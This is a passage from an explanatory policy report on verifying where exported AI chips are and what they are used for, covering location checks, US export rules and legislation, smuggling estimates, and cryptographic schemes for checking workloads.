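The second assumption is that the checks are independent. AI chips often come eight to a server, and a thief would probably take whole servers. An inspector who opens 38 servers and checks all eight chips in each has made 304 checks, but has learned about only 38 servers. If 1 percent of the servers are gone, the chance of discovering this is about 32 percent. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would bring the chance back to 95 percent, but would require much more walking.

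The third is that the owner can't influence which chips are inspected. Inspectors should draw the serial numbers from the registry themselves, on the day of the inspection, and insist on seeing those chips. If the owner can say that a cabinet is temporarily unavailable, it can hide missing chips by claiming they are in that cabinet.

The formula can't determine what chance of discovery a government should accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

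### Locating a chip by signal

Inspectors can also let the chip report from a distance. The procedure goes by several names, including delay-based and ping-based location verification, and has three steps:

1. A landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a new random number as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
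3. The server checks the signature against the registry and notes how long the reply took.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × t kilometers away. A 10-millisecond round trip, for example, puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers. Without the random number, the owner could record signatures in advance and play them back from a computer close to the server.

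Suppose the chip should be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. All of mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometers away, so a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't there. This holds even if the owner sent the signal by radio, which travels about 1.5 times as fast as light in fiber and raises the maximum possible distance to 1,500 kilometers. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a researcher named Grunewald similarly says that officials can rule out that the chip is farther away than its intended buyer.

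A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Delays, whether from the owner or a slow network, can therefore cause a false alarm by making a chip in Malaysia look as if it might be in China, but they can't make a chip in China look as if it were in Malaysia. Real replies are always slower than the theoretical limit because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

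The closer a landmark server is to a border, the faster the reply must be to show which country a chip is in. For a server in northern Vietnam, less than 200 kilometers from China, a 10-millisecond reply would be too slow; it would have to arrive within 2 milliseconds. Adding servers helps because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. If B moved its chips from a university to an army laboratory across town, the reply times would be much the same.

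Other ways of locating a chip are less reliable when its owner is dishonest. GPS is far more precise, but IAPS notes that its signals are easier to falsify. CSET considered estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to, but judged that this is not secure enough.

The method assumes that the secret key exists only inside the registered chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the reply would be fast and valid. If attackers have to take chips apart one at a time, extracting each key may cost more than they would gain from smuggling the chip. But a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would undermine the method for all of those chips.

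Tee and Happel propose identifying the chips by hardware fingerprints, which are physical characteristics of each processor, instead of by keys. In small-scale tests, they re-identified processors with up to 100 percent accuracy. A working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips as they age and run at different temperatures. If it wrongly rejected 0.1 percent of genuine replies, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce about 100 false alarms.

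Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have tested a way to verify a device's location without having to trust the device. They placed two stations 195 meters apart in one building and used entangled photons, linked particles of light whose information nobody can copy without disturbing it, to confirm that the responding equipment was between them. Tampering or device errors make the test fail. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) reports that one of the physicists estimated practical use was more than a decade away. Even then, the test would confirm only the position of the quantum equipment, and somebody would still have to link that equipment to a particular AI chip.

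Delay-based checks also fail for chips disconnected from the network. IAPS adds that these checks show little during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are installed. Some owners, especially armies and companies that handle secret data, have good reasons to keep chips offline. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off, in storage or in another country.

Inspectors can still use the lack of a reply to choose which chips to check. Suppose B has diverted 100 of its 100,000 chips, and 2 percent of the rest are silent at any time for innocent reasons. Without the signals, finding at least one diverted chip with 95 percent probability takes about 3,000 random checks. With them, inspectors can sample from only the roughly 2,100 silent chips, and about 60 checks give the same probability. This works only if the diverted chips can't send false replies and B has to produce any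 silent chip on request.

### Signals or inspectors?

CSET compared the available methods in September 2026 and favored the same combination, a central signal-based system with physical inspections to follow up leads. It considered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. A method had to produce claims that others could verify, locate chips accurately, resist tampering and allow repeated checks. Only physical inspections and signal-based checks met all four criteria.

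The CSET researchers compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals. Signals have an economic advantage in a large fleet because a server can send one more challenge for almost nothing, while inspectors have to travel.

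The result is strong within the model, but all 10 million scenarios could share the same mistaken assumption. The simulation also concerns American export controls, where the opponents are mostly smugglers seeking profit. A government that has signed a treaty and diverts its own chips can spend far more on extracting keys than the chips are worth on the black market, so in that case the sender should rely more on inspectors than the cost comparison suggests.

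IAPS earlier estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET is less optimistic, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and saying the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. It expects the checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

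CSET recommends that the landmark servers be run by a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department. A chip company would have a conflict of interest because it earns money from the customers it would have to report. Two states with a treaty would need an operator they both trust, because whoever controls the servers could hide a violation or invent one.

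### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia has built such a system. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to servers run by Nvidia. Customers would install it as an optional software update. The feature became part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor the condition of their chips.

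According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses a program on the customer's servers, whose code is public, to collect data on the chips without changing anything and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. On the two newer generations it also provides attestation, which is data signed by the chip showing that it is genuine and correctly configured. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which cites The Register, adds that the signed data includes power use, temperature and network delay.

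On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool at some neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data center processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still where they should be. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

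The announcement left out several details that a verifier would need. Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start or how it would determine locations during government audits. It also disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The figure of 100,000 shows that many customers can run the software, but not how many diverted chips it has found or whether anyone has tried to fool it.

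The covered customers also differ from the ones a verifier worries about most. A smuggler's front company would presumably rather not install the tool, and a company that installs it and keeps its chips online has little to hide. The new requirement could help if Nvidia refuses to supply customers who stay silent.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 to make such checks compulsory, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable,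 allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

The bill leaves open whether the mechanism is software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular audits at the buyer's site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, presents this flexibility as an advantage because chipmakers could use whatever is feasible. This flexibility also means a company might comply without ever sending a signal to a chip. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying an MIT Technology Review article, the options include site inspections and sworn statements by companies.

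A second rule, also due within a year, would require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, after a reasonable time for repairs. They would also have to report signs of tampering. Under a signal-based system, companies would therefore have to report any chip that sends no signal for a prolonged period, which partly solves the problem of disconnected chips.

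In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the inspections in the committee's text are optional and only "periodic". She says she has no legal experience, but this objection doesn't require any. Inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

Suppose an owner lends 10,000 of its 100,000 chips to a forbidden user for eleven months and takes them back before the annual visit. Inspectors will find nothing missing even if they check every chip. If they instead visit on a secret, randomly chosen day, there is about a 92 percent chance that the chips are away, in which case checking 300 chips would almost certainly reveal it. Moving 10,000 chips across borders twice a year would be expensive and conspicuous, so this method is better suited to small diversions. The Commerce Department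 could also prescribe surprise visits, since the quoted definition doesn't forbid them, but Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require the department to do so.

She also criticized the deadlines. The May 2025 version required the first mechanisms within 180 days. For more advanced mechanisms, the committee's version allows two years for an assessment and up to two more before the department may require them. It also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty. That is a good argument, since the record would be hard to reconstruct for chips that have changed hands several times.

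Other critics object to the whole approach. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (May 2025) argued that tracking chips in real time wasn't feasible at scale, and that a location means little without context. A processor in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second objection is stronger, because even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using the chip, including customers who rent it from abroad.

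In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it. According to Infobae, Foster added that they had never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

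Foster's account fits the other evidence better than the association's, though neither side is neutral. Foster wants the bill to pass, and the association's members would bear its costs. Researchers had already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Eight months after the association's letter, Nvidia announced that it would require its own tool abroad. The checks are still "untested" in one respect, because no public test has shown how well they work when a well-funded owner tries to defeat them.

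The group also complained that trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before any law required it, even though few companies would deploy it at that scale without a law. Voluntary adoption of Fleet Intelligence has reached 100,000 processors, which partly overcomes this problem.

The bill nearly passed as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In late November, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, called for its adoption (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, wrote that the text had barely changed but that negotiators had not yet released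 the final version. Both chambers still had to vote on the package. In R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton complained that attaching the proposal to the defense bill was inhibiting debate on it.

Eastland described the mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that choice, a company could opt for inventory software, which CSET judged insufficiently secure. Much would then depend on the rules the Commerce Department writes after the bill becomes law.

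### What the receiver wants to verify

A receiving state can check fairly easily that it got all the chips it paid for or that the treaty promised. It can count the chips, compare their signatures with the manufacturer's list and run a standard calculation on each to see whether its speed is right. A chip that passes is probably genuine and undamaged.

A state receiving chips also wants to know that they contain no hidden controls, which is much harder to establish. In July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to question it about possible back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. A back door is a hidden way into a system that an outsider might use to spy on it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. TRT World later reported that the regulator had asked whether location features could give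 the United States such access, and that Nvidia firmly rejected this too.

A denial from Nvidia can't settle the matter, because the regulator is asking it to prove a negative, as Pakistan did with American nuclear controls. The regulator also had some reason to be suspicious. If US authorities put undisclosed trackers in some shipments, as Reuters reported in August 2025, foreign buyers can't safely assume that they have been told about every American device in a shipment.

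According to TRT World, security specialists say designers can build location checks without compromising the chip or its user's secrets. The check only needs to send the chip a random number and get a signature back. Fleet Intelligence sends much more, including power use and temperature, which might reveal when a data center is busy and perhaps something about its work. A treaty could limit the messages to what the location check needs, and the chips' recipient could install a gateway that blocks everything else.

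The receiver can also limit what the sender learns about where the chips are. A reply that only places a chip within 1,000 kilometers of a landmark server is of little use to a missile planner. If the agreement only requires the chips to stay in the country, the two sides can choose landmark servers that confirm only that. The method's imprecision becomes a problem if the agreement also forbids moving chips between buildings.

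Because the Fleet Intelligence code is public, B's engineers can read the program that runs on their servers and confirm that it only collects data. They can't read the chip's circuits in the same way, and later software updates may add functions. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would let the authorities locate a diverted processor but not disable it. But Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year, under which advanced processors would need a license to operate. A receiver may reasonably ask whether the chips it accepts today could later come under such a rule.

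B could take some of the chips apart and look for hidden circuits, but sampling helps B much less than it helps A. Diversion affects particular chips, so each additional check gives A another chance to find one missing. A hidden control would probably be part of the design and therefore present in every chip. If B's engineers overlook it in the first chip, they will probably overlook it in the next 299.

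## How well have checks on exported chips worked?

US export controls are the closest test so far of whether a sender can keep transferred chips where they are allowed to be. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. For most of that time, it relied on licenses, company records and occasional visits. Checks that use signals to locate chips came too late to affect the figures published so far.

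### How many chips have smugglers taken?

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from indirect evidence. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model, which combines several uncertain inputs into a range of likely totals.

A later estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power as the smuggled chips. Its median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate, because Epoch AI covers a longer period and counts a fast new chip as more than one H100.

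Court indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. These chips were diverted or went missing, and the missing ones are not necessarily in China. Epoch AI says they equal roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which would put China's legal and domestic compute at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On that basis, smuggled chips could make up between a fifth and more than half of China's total. A treaty partner could not tell from so wide a range whether China had stayed within a limit on its compute.

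The low end of the range is close to the number of chips already traced, so the rest of the range depends on how much smuggling went unnoticed. Journalists and prosecutors eventually traced at most 45 percent of the chips if the true total is 660,000, and less than 20 percent if it is 1.6 million. Both percentages include chips that investigators learned about too late to stop the shipment.

Customs records offer a partly independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers who lied to Malaysian customs but declared the goods on arrival would produce such a gap. Some legal trade could also produce one, because customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through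 Hong Kong may appear in only one of the two figures. Some servers also contain no restricted chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

Journalists have found more direct evidence for shorter periods. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) reports a Financial Times finding that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in the three months after the United States tightened its controls. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. This is strong evidence that a large black market existed, but multiplying the figure by four would give a poor annual estimate, because buyers may have rushed to replace chips they could no longer get legally.

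Nvidia says that known diversion is insignificant. This may be true as a share of its worldwide sales, but the chips Epoch AI traced would alone have added about a quarter to the compute China had from other sources. The claim also can't show that the checks work, because it covers only known diversion, and a company that looked less carefully at its customers would know of less.

### Prosecutions, inspections and Megaspeed

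By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a statement by the Justice and Commerce departments reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. If the charges hold up in court, they will be difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's claim. But the number of cases is weak evidence of the trend in smuggling, because it also rises when prosecutors work harder.

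Smugglers have learned to prepare for inspections. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited reporting by The Information on smugglers who received notice of a visit. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other machines. Signature checks or surprise visits would have made this much harder. The Information's journalists had also interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

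In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer uses them as declared. Each visit requires staff and usually the host government's cooperation. CNAS reports that the enforcement budget of BIS, the US export-control agency, has fallen in real terms even though the agency took on many new restrictions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

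A serious inspection program would not need a huge staff. If a sender visited 200 foreign data centers twice a year, and each visit took two officials a week, including travel and paperwork, the work would total 800 person-weeks a year, or about 18 full-time inspectors. Their salaries would be tiny compared with the price of the chips. Paying them would probably be easier than finding enough people who can examine a server and getting 200 operators to let them in.

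The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024 over suspected diversion of AI chips to China. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and carried out an on-site check with Singaporean authorities in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

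On 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Companies on this list need a license to receive American exports, which the department will probably refuse, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Business Standard's *Explained* notes that the department acted because of a risk of diversion, a lower standard than a proven violation. After two years, a request for records and an inspection, the US government had still not said publicly whether any chips were missing.

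The delay may have mattered less than it seems, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. But an Entity List entry also binds other American exporters, and politicians from both parties criticized the department for taking so long. Apparently the difficulty lay in acting on problems as well as detecting them. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and the Korea Times cites a June Reuters report that the government had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT.

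A smuggler has to consider both the chance of being discovered and the chance of then being punished. Suppose a smuggler gains 10 points by diverting chips and loses 40 if punished. With a 45 percent chance of discovery and certain punishment, the expected loss is 18 points, which is more than the gain. If the authorities punish only half of the cases they discover, the expected loss falls to 9 points and diversion becomes slightly worthwhile.

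### Renting a chip from abroad

A company can also use a restricted chip without moving it. It rents capacity in a foreign data center, sends its data and program over the internet, and downloads the trained model. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a chip that is legally installed overseas and stays there while a customer in a restricted country uses its computing power. This chip would pass every inspection and location check because it is where its owner says it is.

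The operator can close the account later, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded.

Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers grew quickly after the United States restricted direct sales to China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, partly because data centers there could serve Chinese customers. In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance, both Chinese companies, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to MeriTalk.

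It is unclear whether those customers broke any rule. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether this included renting out the chips. BIS had also advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. It now holds that the 2023 rule always covered rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". Two states that want to verify a chip agreement would therefore need to specify in writing whether remote use by a foreign customer counts as diversion. Otherwise, they could agree on every fact about a data center and still disagree about whether its owner had complied.

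### The November 2026 rule

BIS tried to settle the question with a new rule, which it filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers need a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center if they know that it gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

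The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among their own buildings.

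A customer might still split its work among operators unaware of each other. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten companies, it would have 7,000, but each company would see a customer below the threshold. BIS might consider the ten sites linked if the customer used them for a single training run, but someone would first have to notice that it was doing so. If Harack and colleagues' assumption about scattered training is right, the customer would lose little by splitting the work.

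Compliance depends mostly on documents. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. Before a sale, the exporter obtains records of how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly.
2. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before proceeding. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming in such cases that the exporter knows of a violation.
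3. The exporter tells the buyer that any later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorization. This also applies to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.
4. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect, which means by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue.

The second step is also a good idea for an agreement between states. Ordinarily, an exporter that asks no questions can claim it knew nothing. Under the rule, a data center's refusal to answer counts against the exporter, so the exporter has a reason to insist on an answer.

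The records are weaker evidence, because the exporter reviews what the data center has written about its customers, and BIS can review what the exporter has kept. If a Chinese company rents through a front company and the data center misses this, the exporter and BIS probably will too. Ownership records also can't show whether an apparently independent customer is training a model for somebody else. National Law Review says the rule covers such indirect access, but proving it would require information about the customer's computing work.

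One exemption depends directly on what the chips are used for. An exporter needs no license if the data center runs only recommender systems for the restricted companies, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. An operator could describe a large training run as a recommender system, and BIS would need a way to monitor workloads to detect this.

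Host governments can provide evidence that doesn't come from the exporter. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a data center with 10,000 busy chips would use 14 megawatts. If it used only 7, an inspector would have reason to ask whether half of the chips were idle or gone. But the inspector couldn't tell from power use whether the customer was Malaysian or Chinese.

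The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate rentals. Congress has not passed that bill, so a company could challenge parts of the rule in court. As of early December 2026, the 90-day deadline had not arrived, and it was too soon to know how many data centers would apply for a license or stop serving Chinese customers.

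### Conditions on licensed sales

A license allows the sender to set conditions before the chips leave. The United States uses this power differently depending on the destination.

For exports to China, the main condition is the type of chip. The H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a license in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This limit is easy to verify because an official can check the model before shipment. But finding out whether a buyer in China has passed a legally imported H200 to the army requires access to the building that houses it or to the chip's workload.

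The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. It exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent company if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. These reports could help BIS keep track of the chips, but they only record what suppliers deliver, not what happens afterwards. American ownership does not exempt a buyer from the separate rule on renting to restricted customers.

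Exporting chips to the United Arab Emirates, one of the Gulf states that have made large deals for them, also requires a license unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. This exception, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), moves much of the checking from individual shipments to the approval of companies. That is efficient if an approved company's behavior stays the same, but a sender would still want to repeat the review because a company can change its owners, managers or customers after approval.

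If a large deal is delivered in stages, the sender can threaten to withhold later shipments from a buyer that diverts chips. Suppose a buyer expects five yearly shipments, each worth 100 points to it, and could gain 150 points by diverting the first. If discovery ended the deal, the buyer would lose four shipments worth 400 points, so diversion would be worthwhile only if it put the chance of discovery below 37.5 percent. The threat doesn't work for the last shipment, when the buyer has no later deliveries to lose. It also works badly on a buyer that doesn't want many more American chips, which may be true of China if Bessent is right about the orders.

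### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is closer to an agreement than export controls are, because these governments have accepted a shared responsibility.

The published accounts describe no way to verify compliance. Business Today reports that the signatories will strengthen their safeguards, set up working groups on supply chain weaknesses and share information on where supply chains need to be diversified. Neither its report nor VOA's mentions inspections, a common chip registry or a body to judge whether members have kept their promises. The working groups could propose such measures later.

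It also matters which countries signed the declaration. Of the five that BIS singled out for diversion risk, only Singapore did. Its authorities had already joined American agents at Megaspeed in June 2025, more than a year before the declaration, so the two governments could evidently cooperate on an inspection without it. But a standing agreement might have settled in advance how quickly inspectors could enter, which records they could copy and when they had to report.

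### An unwilling receiver

Checks on exported chips would probably work better under an agreement with a willing receiver than they have under export controls. China did not agree to the American restrictions and has no duty to help enforce them. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November measures, according to NDTV. American investigators have to trace the chips from outside, through sellers, middlemen and third-country governments, while the buyers can operate in a country whose government objects to the investigation.

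Under an agreement, the receiving state could let inspectors into its data centers, require owners to register their chips and prosecute companies that moved them. It could also share its customs records. Epoch AI had to infer smuggling from a mismatch between two national totals, but a Chinese customs officer could presumably look up which companies had imported the servers. Investigators could then visit the buyers and check the chips.

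Other weaknesses would remain even if the receiving government were willing to cooperate. The sender's companies would still earn money by selling to suspicious customers, and its government might still delay action on a violation to protect a trade deal. Checks on chip location would still miss remote rental, because the chips stay in their approved place. And if the receiving government itself wanted to divert chips, it could falsify the customs files before handing them over, which a private smuggler usually can't do.

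## Can a state verify what transferred chips are used for?

A state can break an agreement using transferred chips that never leave their approved data center. Suppose state A sells state B 10,000 chips for B's hospitals. State B could use them one week to train a model that finds tumors in X-ray images, and the next week to train a model that the agreement forbids. State A could not detect the change by checking the chips' serial numbers, seals or location.

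*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that American export controls restrict advanced chips for whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If officials could verify how exported chips were used, companies might be able to sell more of them without helping a foreign army.

To rule out the forbidden week, A has to confirm that the work B declares is genuine and permitted, and that the chips did nothing else. The agreement must therefore define "permitted" in terms a computer can test, such as a ban on certain training data or a limit on the number of operations in a training run. Some differences in purpose leave no trace in a computation. Harack and colleagues give the example of a defender and an attacker who send a model identical questions about computer security. A ban on training certain models is easier to verify than a ban on using permitted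 models for hostile ends.

### From commitment to verdict

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which B proves what its chips did without showing A its code or data. It needs B's own data center and a neutral data center, which the two states build, maintain and secure together so that neither can read the data inside. Engineers from both states inspect the hardware in both buildings, and sensors then watch for tampering. The scheme works as follows:

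1. B's chips train or run a model. Meanwhile, the system makes cryptographic commitments, or short strings, for the code, the input data, the model's weights and the results.
2. A receives the strings, and B keeps the files.
3. A selects some of the strings, and B sends the matching files to the neutral data center in encrypted form.
4. Computers there calculate the strings again. If they match, B has sent the original files.
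5. The computers rerun part of the work or test the files against the agreed rules. A can supply test questions that B doesn't see.
6. Only the verdict leaves the building, and the center deletes B's files.

B has to commit before it knows which records A will select. If it trains the forbidden model and later submits files from the hospital project, the strings won't match. If it submits the real files, the tests can examine the training data, which is far more informative than the chips' heat output or electricity use. A learns whether the files passed without seeing any patient's X-ray.

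A doesn't have to select every record, because a random sample can expose repeated misreporting, just as it can expose missing chips.

The verdicts reveal a little information. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 1,000 verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a sentence of text. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough to learn whether B's data mentions a particular submarine. B will therefore want to read the testing program before it runs. But if B also sees the test questions, it can prepare for them. Letting B read the software but not the questions limits the problem, though B must still accept some questions it hasn't read.

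The scheme also works less well for models that use outside tools such as the internet, as many AI agents do. These models can send information out and bring information in, and the neutral data center can't rerun the internet. Harack and colleagues say the resulting problems may be unresolvable. A hospital model that only reads images is much easier to verify.

### Existing chips or new devices?

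The commitments can come from the AI chips themselves or from separate devices on the network cables, and Harack and colleagues describe a version of each. The rest of the scheme, including the neutral data center, is the same in both.

| | Confidential computing on existing chips | New devices on network cables |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Some leading chips already have the features | The parts are familiar, but nobody has shown a complete system |
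| What the states must trust | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Devices that both states can inspect or build together |
| Older chips | Excluded if they lack the features | Included if devices cover all their connections |
| Speed of rollout | Quick for chips that have the features | Slower to start, because somebody has to build, test and install the devices |

With confidential computing, a chip's attestation also identifies the code the chip ran, so A can check the code without seeing the data. Researchers have published attacks on current confidential-computing hardware. These attacks matter more in a treaty than in an ordinary cloud service, because B owns the building and has physical access to the chips.

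B has its own reason for doubt if A's companies designed the chips. Harack and colleagues say nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Engineers can examine a network device more easily, because it does one narrow job and doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing. The two states could produce it together in an older factory. New verification features inside AI chips would have the same trust problem as existing ones and would reach data centers only as owners replaced their chips.

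*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* shows how a network device could work without any processor that both sides trust. The device sits where data enters and leaves the data center, and makes commitments to everything that passes. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives B a copy of whatever the device sends to A, so B can confirm that only commitments go out. The device also uses random numbers that the two states generate jointly to overwrite the parts of each packet where B might hide a message. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that B can't signal through their timing.

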